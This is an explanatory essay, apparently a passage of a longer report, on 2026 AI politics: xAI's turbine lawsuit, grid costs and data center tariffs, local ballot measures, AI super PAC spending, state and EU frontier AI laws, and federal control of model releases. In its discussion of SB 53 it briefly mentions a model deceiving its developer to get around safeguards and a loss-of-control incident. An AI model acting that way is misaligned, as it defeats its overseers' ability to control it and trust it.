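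The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution rules, alleging that the company ran 27 turbines in Southaven without an air permit. The NAACP does not have to prove that the turbines made anyone ill, so the court faces a much easier question than whether a chatbot caused a death. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and fine xAI for each day of violation. In May, the NAACP asked for an order to shut the turbines down while the case continues.

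xAI answered that its turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. The Justice Department took xAI's side in June, as Moon (2026), in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*, reported. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP itself, seeking a declaration that it does have that power, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

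On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and that the NAACP had the right to sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns, also faces a proposed class action by residents who say the plant's noise has lowered their home values, according to Law360's *xAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

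### How grid costs reach household bills

xAI's neighbours worry mainly about what they breathe. A data center that takes its power from the grid can also affect people hundreds of miles away, through their electricity bills.

The utility that owns the local wires is normally a monopoly, so a state commission regulates its prices. When the utility builds a substation or a power line, the commission usually lets it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. The commission uses formulas to divide that cost among households, shops and large industrial users. Households can pay for equipment built mainly for a data center if the formula spreads the cost widely, or if the data center uses much less power than its owner predicted.

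Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years, at $50 million a year. The data center pays the full amount for five years and then closes, leaving $750 million unpaid. If no other large customer needs the equipment and the commission passes the whole remainder to 500,000 households, each owes $1,500 before financing costs, or $100 a year for the next 15 years. Few people would connect that charge with a data center that had closed years earlier.

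The unpaid $750 million is a stranded cost, an investment whose intended customer no longer pays for it. The commission could make the utility's shareholders absorb some of it. But regulators are reluctant to do that when they approved the project, and investors would then want a higher return to fund the next one.

Bills can also rise even if the data center stays open and pays for all its own wires. In some regions, utilities and other suppliers buy capacity, a promise from power stations to be available when demand peaks. More demand raises the price for everyone until somebody builds new supply. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of its capacity auction for the year from June 2025. The estimate included forecast demand,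 so some households began paying for data centers that had not yet been built.

### Making the data center pay

Regulators can put much of this risk back on the data center through a special tariff, a set of prices and conditions for one kind of customer. A minimum-payment contract charges the data center for most of the power capacity it reserved, even if that capacity goes unused, and an exit fee applies if the data center leaves early.

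AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and much of the rest of the state, has one of the best-known tariffs for large data centers. Ohio's regulators approved it in July 2025, and it applies to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts, about the average demand of 20,000 homes. For up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel the project or cannot meet their obligations.

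In the invented example, an 85% minimum lasting 12 years would make the data center pay $42.5 million a year for seven years after it closed, or about $298 million. Each household would still owe $905 because the contract ends eight years before the utility has recovered its money. An exit fee equal to the unpaid balance would cover the shortfall. Companies dislike these terms because they have to commit to a site before they know how much computing they will need. But somebody has to bear that uncertainty, and the company knows much more about its plans than a household does.

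The company also has to be able to pay the exit fee. Data centers often belong to subsidiaries that own little apart from the site, so the fee may be worthless unless the parent company guarantees it or the utility holds collateral. This is a smaller version of the judgment-proof problem in liability law.

After Ohio's tariff set new terms, requests to AEP Ohio for data center power quickly fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the missing projects may have gone to other states, but many were probably never firm plans, since companies often apply to several utilities for one data center. If the utility had built for all 30 gigawatts, its customers could have been left paying for a large amount of unused capacity.

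The tariff does less to limit capacity prices, because AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own the plants that generate it. Virginia's regulators went further in November 2025, approving a new rate class for the largest customers of the utility Dominion, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their reserved transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their reserved generation. Even so, a minimum payment cannot stop a shortage of power plants from raising the market price.

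Strict terms for grid power may also tempt companies to generate their own, as xAI did in Memphis. Household bills would then be less likely to rise, but neighbours could get more noise and dirtier air unless the air regulator was equally strict.

### Whether households gain or lose

Utilities and data center companies argue that large customers can lower everyone else's bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so selling more electricity spreads that cost over more units. If a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, those costs add 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If it sells 12 billion using the same equipment, they add about 8.3 cents.

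Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases than other states. Storm repairs, fuel prices and the replacement of old wires raised bills substantially during that period, so people who blame data centers for every increase are often wrong.

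But those savings depend on spare capacity. Once that runs out, the next data center needs new lines and power stations, which usually cost more than the old ones. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and its legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that the centers were then paying their full share of costs. It also projected that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to the costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy by 2040. Both sides can quote accurate evidence because the studies that found lower prices mostly cover the years before the largest AI projects needed power.

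Tax revenue is also uneven. In five Virginia localities with established data center industries, the audit commission found that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Loudoun County is at the top of that range, so it can keep property taxes on homes lower. The Memphis city council voted to reserve a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to the company's facilities.

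State governments often give up substantial tax revenue to attract data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First that puts the projected cost in Texas at about $3.3 billion. A county can benefit greatly from a project while the state bears the cost of the exemption.

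Defenders of the exemptions reply that a state loses no tax on a building that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. The argument is strong for one state acting alone but much weaker for all the states together, since they are partly paying companies to choose between them. A typical data center also provides few lasting jobs, employing about 50 people full time after construction ends.

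### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose the option less favourable to data centers in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article on the election reference site Ballotpedia. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

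| What the measure would do | Result | Number | Where | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | Approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Yes |
| Ban some, such as large ones | Approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Yes |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine | Yes |
| Introduce zoning rules | Approved | 2 | Ohio | Yes |
| Require voter approval for certain large projects | Approved | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Yes |
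| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | Approved | 1 | Ohio | Yes |
| Express opposition | Approved | 2 | Illinois | No |
| Express support | Defeated | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | No |
| Allow data centers on particular land | Defeated | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Yes |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a data center company | Defeated | 1 | Ohio | Yes |
| Require extra review of large developments | Defeated | 1 | North Dakota | Yes |

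Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that voters had rejected data centers in 46 of 47 local referendums the previous week, across "some thirteen states". He linked to Ballotpedia, but *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) shows that its figure of 47 covers the whole year to November 13. Voters had decided six of those measures before November 3 and favoured limits every time, so the result for November 3 alone was 40 of 41.

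The count of thirteen states, which Ruddock also gives, is harder to explain. One of the extra states is probably Michigan, which was on Ballotpedia's September list but not among the ten that voted in November.

The results show strong local opposition but overstate its extent slightly. Four of the 41 measures concerned separate pieces of land in one Ohio town, Wilmington. As of September, 31 of the 38 measures then planned for the year came from citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*), so most votes took place where opponents had already organised. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

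Harwood, North Dakota, was the one exception on November 3. Voters there rejected the extra reviews by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor warned against treating the result as a simple vote on data centers. The measure would not have affected the large data center already planned there.

Clarksville, Arkansas, is a clearer counterexample. On December 1 its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). A company normally repays such bonds itself, but it benefits because it can pay the town an agreed amount instead of ordinary property tax. Including Clarksville's two measures, 46 of the year's 49 have gone against data centers. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, are due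 to vote later in December.

Voters cannot always get a measure onto the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, residents tried to force a vote on an ordinance granting tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled in March that the ordinance was not subject to a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked a legal description of the land. Even when a moratorium passes, it is temporary. The three in Maine last six months, so the towns have to write better rules within that time or vote again.

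### Where the projects go, and what developers change

A developer refused by one town can try another, because models can be trained far from their users and many places have enough land and power. If well-organised towns refuse, projects may end up in poorer or more rural areas where residents have fewer lawyers and rules are weaker. Texas counties, for example, generally have no power to zone land. Georgia and Maine have just elected governors who want statewide pauses, according to Ruddock. Such pauses would stop companies from pitting towns in the same state against each other, but companies could still build in another state.

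xAI's move to Southaven looks like a case of this, since its affiliate bought the site on the day its opponents appealed in Memphis. The timing could be a coincidence, and the site's old power station and nearness to the second data center were attractions in themselves. What happened next also shows a limit to the strategy. The Clean Air Act applies in both states, so the NAACP could follow xAI into Mississippi and sue there. National rules on pollution or grid costs protect a town whether or not it has organised, which supports Huq's argument that local resistance has to lead to action by states and eventually Congress.

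Nobody yet has good evidence on where most rejected projects go. Some were probably speculative and would never have gone ahead. Opposition is also spreading, which makes it harder for developers to find alternative sites where they won't face it. Ohio's Adams County voted to zone its unincorporated areas, where a developer might otherwise expect little resistance. But Ohio already has more than 200 working data centers, and the November votes do not close any of them.

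A local ban mostly means higher costs and delays for a frontier developer. Many data centers belong to specialist companies, such as Serverfarm in Clarksville, and an AI developer that rents computers from one may not notice when a particular town refuses a data center. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the whole industry. Bans are a crude way to do this because they affect companies regardless of their safety records and also apply to computers that store hospital records.

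A town cannot easily make more responsible AI development a condition of approving a data center. American courts expect the conditions on a land-use permit to relate to the project's effects on the area. A council could require quieter cooling fans, but it would struggle to defend a requirement for independent tests of whether a model can help hackers. Few councils would know how to judge the results of such tests.

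The pressure has had more effect on how companies build. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines from the first Memphis site after the NAACP threatened to sue, but then ran others in Mississippi. In early 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic each promised to cover electricity costs that their data centers would otherwise push onto other customers. Opposition to data centers had been growing for more than a year by then, and both companies had an interest in calming it. Either could later withdraw its promise, but a utility commission can write the same obligation into a tariff, which would also bind companies that made no such promise.

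## Elections, lobbying and AI laws

In a data center referendum, residents vote on a single building, but legislatures and regulators make the rules for AI models. These bodies deal with thousands of other subjects and hear from companies far more often than from most voters. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than a large public in which each person has a small one. The 2026 midterm elections fit his argument imperfectly, although AI looks like a textbook case of it.

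### Olson's argument

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $2 billion each and save 100 million households $200 each. The households would gain $20 billion in total, twice what the companies would lose. But a developer that spends $25 million on lobbying can expect to gain if the lobbying raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than 1.25 percentage points. A household that gives $50 to the campaign for the rule barely changes the rule's chances, and it gets the $200 if the rule passes whether or not it gave. Most households will sensibly keep their money, so the campaign may never start.

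In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole effort, even though the others benefit for free. Olson thought large groups could overcome the free-rider problem mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members benefits outsiders couldn't get, such as a union's insurance or a professional journal. A campaign for safer AI has few such benefits to offer.

The theory underestimates the role of people who give money to a cause without expecting to profit. A rich donor can pay to set up a group that thousands of small donors would never have started. Voting takes little effort, so a public that cares enough can defeat a better-funded opponent. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called it "entrepreneurial politics" when somebody mobilises a scattered public against a concentrated industry, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s.

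Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, and majorities of both parties chose "too fast". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup finding that 70% oppose building AI data centers in their area. But these polls don't measure what people would give up for their views.

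According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, 56% of midterm voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centers, that figure would include voters who worried only about electricity bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI mostly did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Both findings can be true, because a voter can care a lot about AI and choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

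### Who paid for the midterms

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related election spending. One of them, Leading the Future, whose donors caused the dispute at OpenAI, wants light regulation and a single national standard. It raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a tracker of technology money in politics. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together, so four people supplied $75 million of the total. This strongly fits Olson's argument that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups.

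Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but it too is backed by large donors. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and it does not have to name its donors.

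The network's super PACs do have to name their donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from five of his employees. It also mentions critics who think Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. The donors may well be sincere, since several of them work on safety. But the main organised opposition to one group of AI investors depended heavily on donors who own shares in another AI company.

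The industry's critics outspent it in the congressional races. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by November 6, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The trackers seem to differ mostly on how much Leading the Future spent, since Citation Needed puts that network's spending alone at $37.6 million. That is still less than the $44.4 million from the industry's critics.

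AI companies also spend money outside congressional campaigns. Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Companies also lobby between elections, and Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025. Campaign Legal Center calculates that AI developers and their leading figures gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it is not a good measure of how united the industry is.

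### What the money bought

The biggest fight was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

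Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. After his victory, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress but had not gained an obvious ally there. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) casts doubt on whether the result will make other candidates afraid to campaign for AI safety. The race could encourage or discourage a state legislator who is considering an AI bill, because it showed that such a bill can attract millions of dollars against its author and even more in support.

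In the autumn, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Both networks had mixed results in some of those races, according to figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
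| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican). Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
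| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent in South Carolina, attacked her over the industry's support and called her "Data Center Darline". That may have hurt Graham, but Democrats won almost everywhere that night. Gage reports that all 11 candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance and another populist group, Tomorrow Together, lost. Any group that mostly opposed Republicans in close races would have had an excellent record in November 2026, even if its advertisements changed no votes.

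A political network can also improve its record by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and then advertised a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

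Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may still buy influence, because the winner may be more willing to take the donor's call. It may also discourage other politicians from proposing bills, an effect that election results cannot show. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about its effect on votes, but what the next Congress does about state AI laws will be a better test of its influence. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend on that debate.

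### The fight over preemption

The two networks disagree mainly about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Leading the Future's national standard would replace stronger state rules. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze what the states are doing, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An attempt to add a similar provision to a defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force.

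Supporters of federal preemption have a reasonable case. An AI model is the same product in every state, and complying with fifty different laws could overwhelm a start-up, while OpenAI could hire more lawyers. California has so many customers and AI companies that its law can become national policy without anyone outside the state having voted for it. The federal government also knows more than any state about foreign espionage and weapons.

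Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so preemption would mostly remove state rules without replacing them. The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem for frontier developers than supporters of preemption suggest, because New York rewrote its law in late 2025 to resemble California's. Much depends on whether a federal law would let states set stricter rules. If it set a good minimum standard and let states exceed it, companies would know the minimum everywhere and a state could still respond to a danger that Congress had missed.

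Olson's theory helps explain why federal preemption of state AI laws matters so much to both sides. An industry can afford to lobby in every state capital, but it has to win or at least limit the damage in all of them, while a small campaign group can concentrate on one sympathetic legislature. Preemption would move the contest to Congress, where a few lawmakers can hold up a bill for years.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

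Campaign groups also face burdens that Olson did not have in mind. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. It demanded, among other things, private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief on Musk's side. The company wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. That is a fair question, since the public would also want to know if a competitor were paying for apparently independent criticism. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena, said Musk had not funded them.

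The explanation fits some of the demands much better than others. A list of donors could show whether Musk was behind a group, but messages about a state bill would mostly show how the group lobbied. Several recipients had no part in the lawsuit. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers refused to cover his organisation after it was subpoenaed. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI may not have intended to intimidate anyone, but a subpoena costs a company of its size almost nothing and can take up weeks of a small charity's time.

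### Critics who want different things

A second difficulty for the industry's critics is that they disagree about what is wrong. Gage sorts AI politics into six factions, and at least four of them distrust the industry for different reasons. AI safety groups worry most about catastrophe, and AI ethics groups about discrimination and other harms that people already suffer. Populists on the left and right object to the companies' power but usually disagree about who should have it instead.

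Some documents bridge these divisions. The Pro-Human AI Declaration could attract both the actors' union and the Institute for Family Studies partly because its call to keep humans in charge lets each group decide what that would require. Separately, 60 groups have called for a moratorium, a much more specific demand that gives possible allies more to disagree with.

In October 2026, 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts signed *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. Most are from the Global Majority, the regions outside Europe and North America where most people live. The letter comes from a project that the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi runs with the Global Network Initiative, which Pielemeier directs. The signatories blame competition between companies and between countries for worsening inequality and leaving regulators further behind. They also argue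 that civil society and academics should help develop assessment methods, instead of leaving this to the companies.

These signatories are in a weaker position than American critics. A hospital in Nairobi may depend on a model from San Francisco, but Kenyans cannot vote for California legislators, and Kenya's regulator has much less leverage over the company than the European Commission does. If the US government and a few companies agreed on how fast AI should advance, people in most other countries would still have no say in the decision.

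The groups could divide the work, but their remedies sometimes conflict. A licensing system might prevent a dangerous release but also protect the largest companies from competition. A ban on new data centers would please many residents but take work from construction unions. The groups also compete for the same donors, and some distrust colleagues whose money comes from an AI company or from effective altruists.

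Groups that support AI regulation cooperate best when they are trying to block a bill. Child-safety campaigners, unions, AI safety groups and Republican governors all opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, since each had a law it wanted to keep or pass. Groups can oppose a bad bill together without settling whom a good one should cover, what it should require and who should enforce it, as they would have to do to write one.

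### What the state and European laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
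| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | The code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
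| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and broadly resembles the other two state laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer, starting in 2028, which no other state requires. Unlike METR's work at Anthropic, these audits will not depend on the company's consent.

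SB 53 requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This is close to the revision log that Stelling and colleagues wanted. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can still weaken a promise as long as it explains why. The law mostly provides answerability, though it also penalizes companies that break their published commitments.

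The reporting duty is also narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar case might not have to be reported. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary.

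A $1 million fine is tiny for the companies these laws cover. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold. OpenAI said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and at that rate it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If skipping a required assessment let a company of that size release a model four weeks sooner, and a tenth of its revenue depended on the release, it would gain about $150 million in sales. A public finding that the company broke the law could still help people suing it.

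The European maximum of 3% would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, or about 11 days of sales. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are much stronger than those of any of the three states. But they have existed only since August 2026 and, like those of OpenAI's safety committee, are hard to judge because nobody has used them. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice. It still has to obey the law, but it can try to show compliance in its own way.

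Europe sets its training-compute threshold at a tenth of California's and has no minimum revenue, so a small company with one very large model has the full duties there. The same company would have lighter duties in California, which spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but its model could help a hacker as much as a large company's could.

The sponsors of the state laws do not think the laws are enough. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The sponsors said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. It is slightly alarming that five lawmakers are asking companies to restrain themselves voluntarily, but a legislature that meets for part of the year may have no quicker option.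 An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law, so the companies might need government permission.

### The federal position

The United States has no federal frontier AI statute of this kind, but the executive branch has started to control releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order created no licensing requirement.

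On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice, whatever the order said.

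Members of Congress have proposed more open ways to do this. The three main regulatory proposals would all create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a company against.
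- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

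Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine objected that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. Casar has since named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would be easier to explain to voters but hard to define, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

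Hashim thinks the Democrats' victory makes strong legislation much more likely. On the morning after the election, he expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Any AI law passed before 2029 will therefore probably need some Republican votes if Trump signs it and many more if he vetoes it, but the SAFE AI draft has only one Republican backer.

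### Control that the public cannot see

The action against Anthropic was faster and more forceful than anything achieved by a scorecard, employee letter or embedded evaluator. A government agency decided that two models should not be available, and they were unavailable for 19 days. Because the Commerce Department could impose consequences, Anthropic was accountable to it, by Bovens's definition, to the extent that the company had to explain itself there.

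It is much less clear that either of them was accountable to the public. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard the government applies, whether it treats companies equally, or what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Voters can punish an administration for its AI policy only if they know roughly what the policy is. Courts are a weak substitute because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

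Some secrecy is justified. If testers discover that a model can break into a particular kind of power station, publishing the details would help attackers. A company's trade secrets deserve some protection too. Speed also matters when a dangerous model is already on sale, and a public hearing in June might have taken longer than the whole withdrawal.

But these reasons for secrecy apply only to technical details, not to the standard the government uses or the fact that it made a decision. The government could disclose which risks it tests for and who has authority to stop a release, and publish a short explanation of each order once the danger has passed. Congressional committees or an inspector general could examine the secret evidence, as they already do for intelligence agencies. Their oversight of those agencies has often been poor, so it would help if the company could also appeal to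 a judge with access to the same evidence.

Without a way to check the government's decisions about AI models, outsiders can't rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC. A few months later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but asked OpenAI to limit the release of one. The models may have posed quite different risks, and nothing public shows that politics affected either decision. But even officials who had acted impartially would have trouble proving it.

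## What doubts about the AI boom do and do not imply

People who call themselves AI sceptics can mean different things. Some believe that investors will lose money, and some that AI cannot do what its makers claim. Others think that AI works but does more harm than good, or that it is too dangerous to build at the present speed. Any one of these beliefs can be true while the other three are false, and each gives voters and lawmakers a different reason to act, or no reason at all.

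### Four kinds of scepticism

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, mainly doubt the finances of the AI boom. They call AI a promising technology but think companies have invested far too much in it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) that there could be an AI bubble even though AI would probably raise productivity. Suppose ten companies each spend a fortune on equally good models, then compete until the price barely covers the electricity. Customers get an excellent service for very little and nobody else is hurt, but the shareholders lose most of their money.

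The linguist Emily Bender doubts the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has been a marketing device since the 1950s and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In a podcast, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the writer Ed Zitron made a more testable claim, that "these models aren't getting better". Technology that doesn't work can still make money. If a company sells software that predicts next year's fashions no better than guesswork, shops may renew their subscriptions for years because they can't tell. The investors would then do well, and the software would harm hardly anyone except the shops that pay for it.

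*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots erode people's skills and control, impose economic costs on marginalised groups, and damage the environment, and it recommends building other kinds of AI instead. A product can work perfectly and still do more harm than good. Suppose a model saves its customers $2 billion a year while the turbines that power it do $3 billion of damage to the neighbours' health. The model is profitable because the company doesn't pay for the damage, and building it more slowly would only postpone the same result.

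Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, objects to the danger and speed of AI development. Someone can share his worry about speed and still think that AI's benefits exceed its harms. Suppose a new model would bring $100 billion in benefits but carry a risk of catastrophe with an expected cost of $10 billion. If six more months of testing would cost $2 billion and remove most of that risk, the company would be moving too fast by releasing the model today, even though that would be better than never releasing it.

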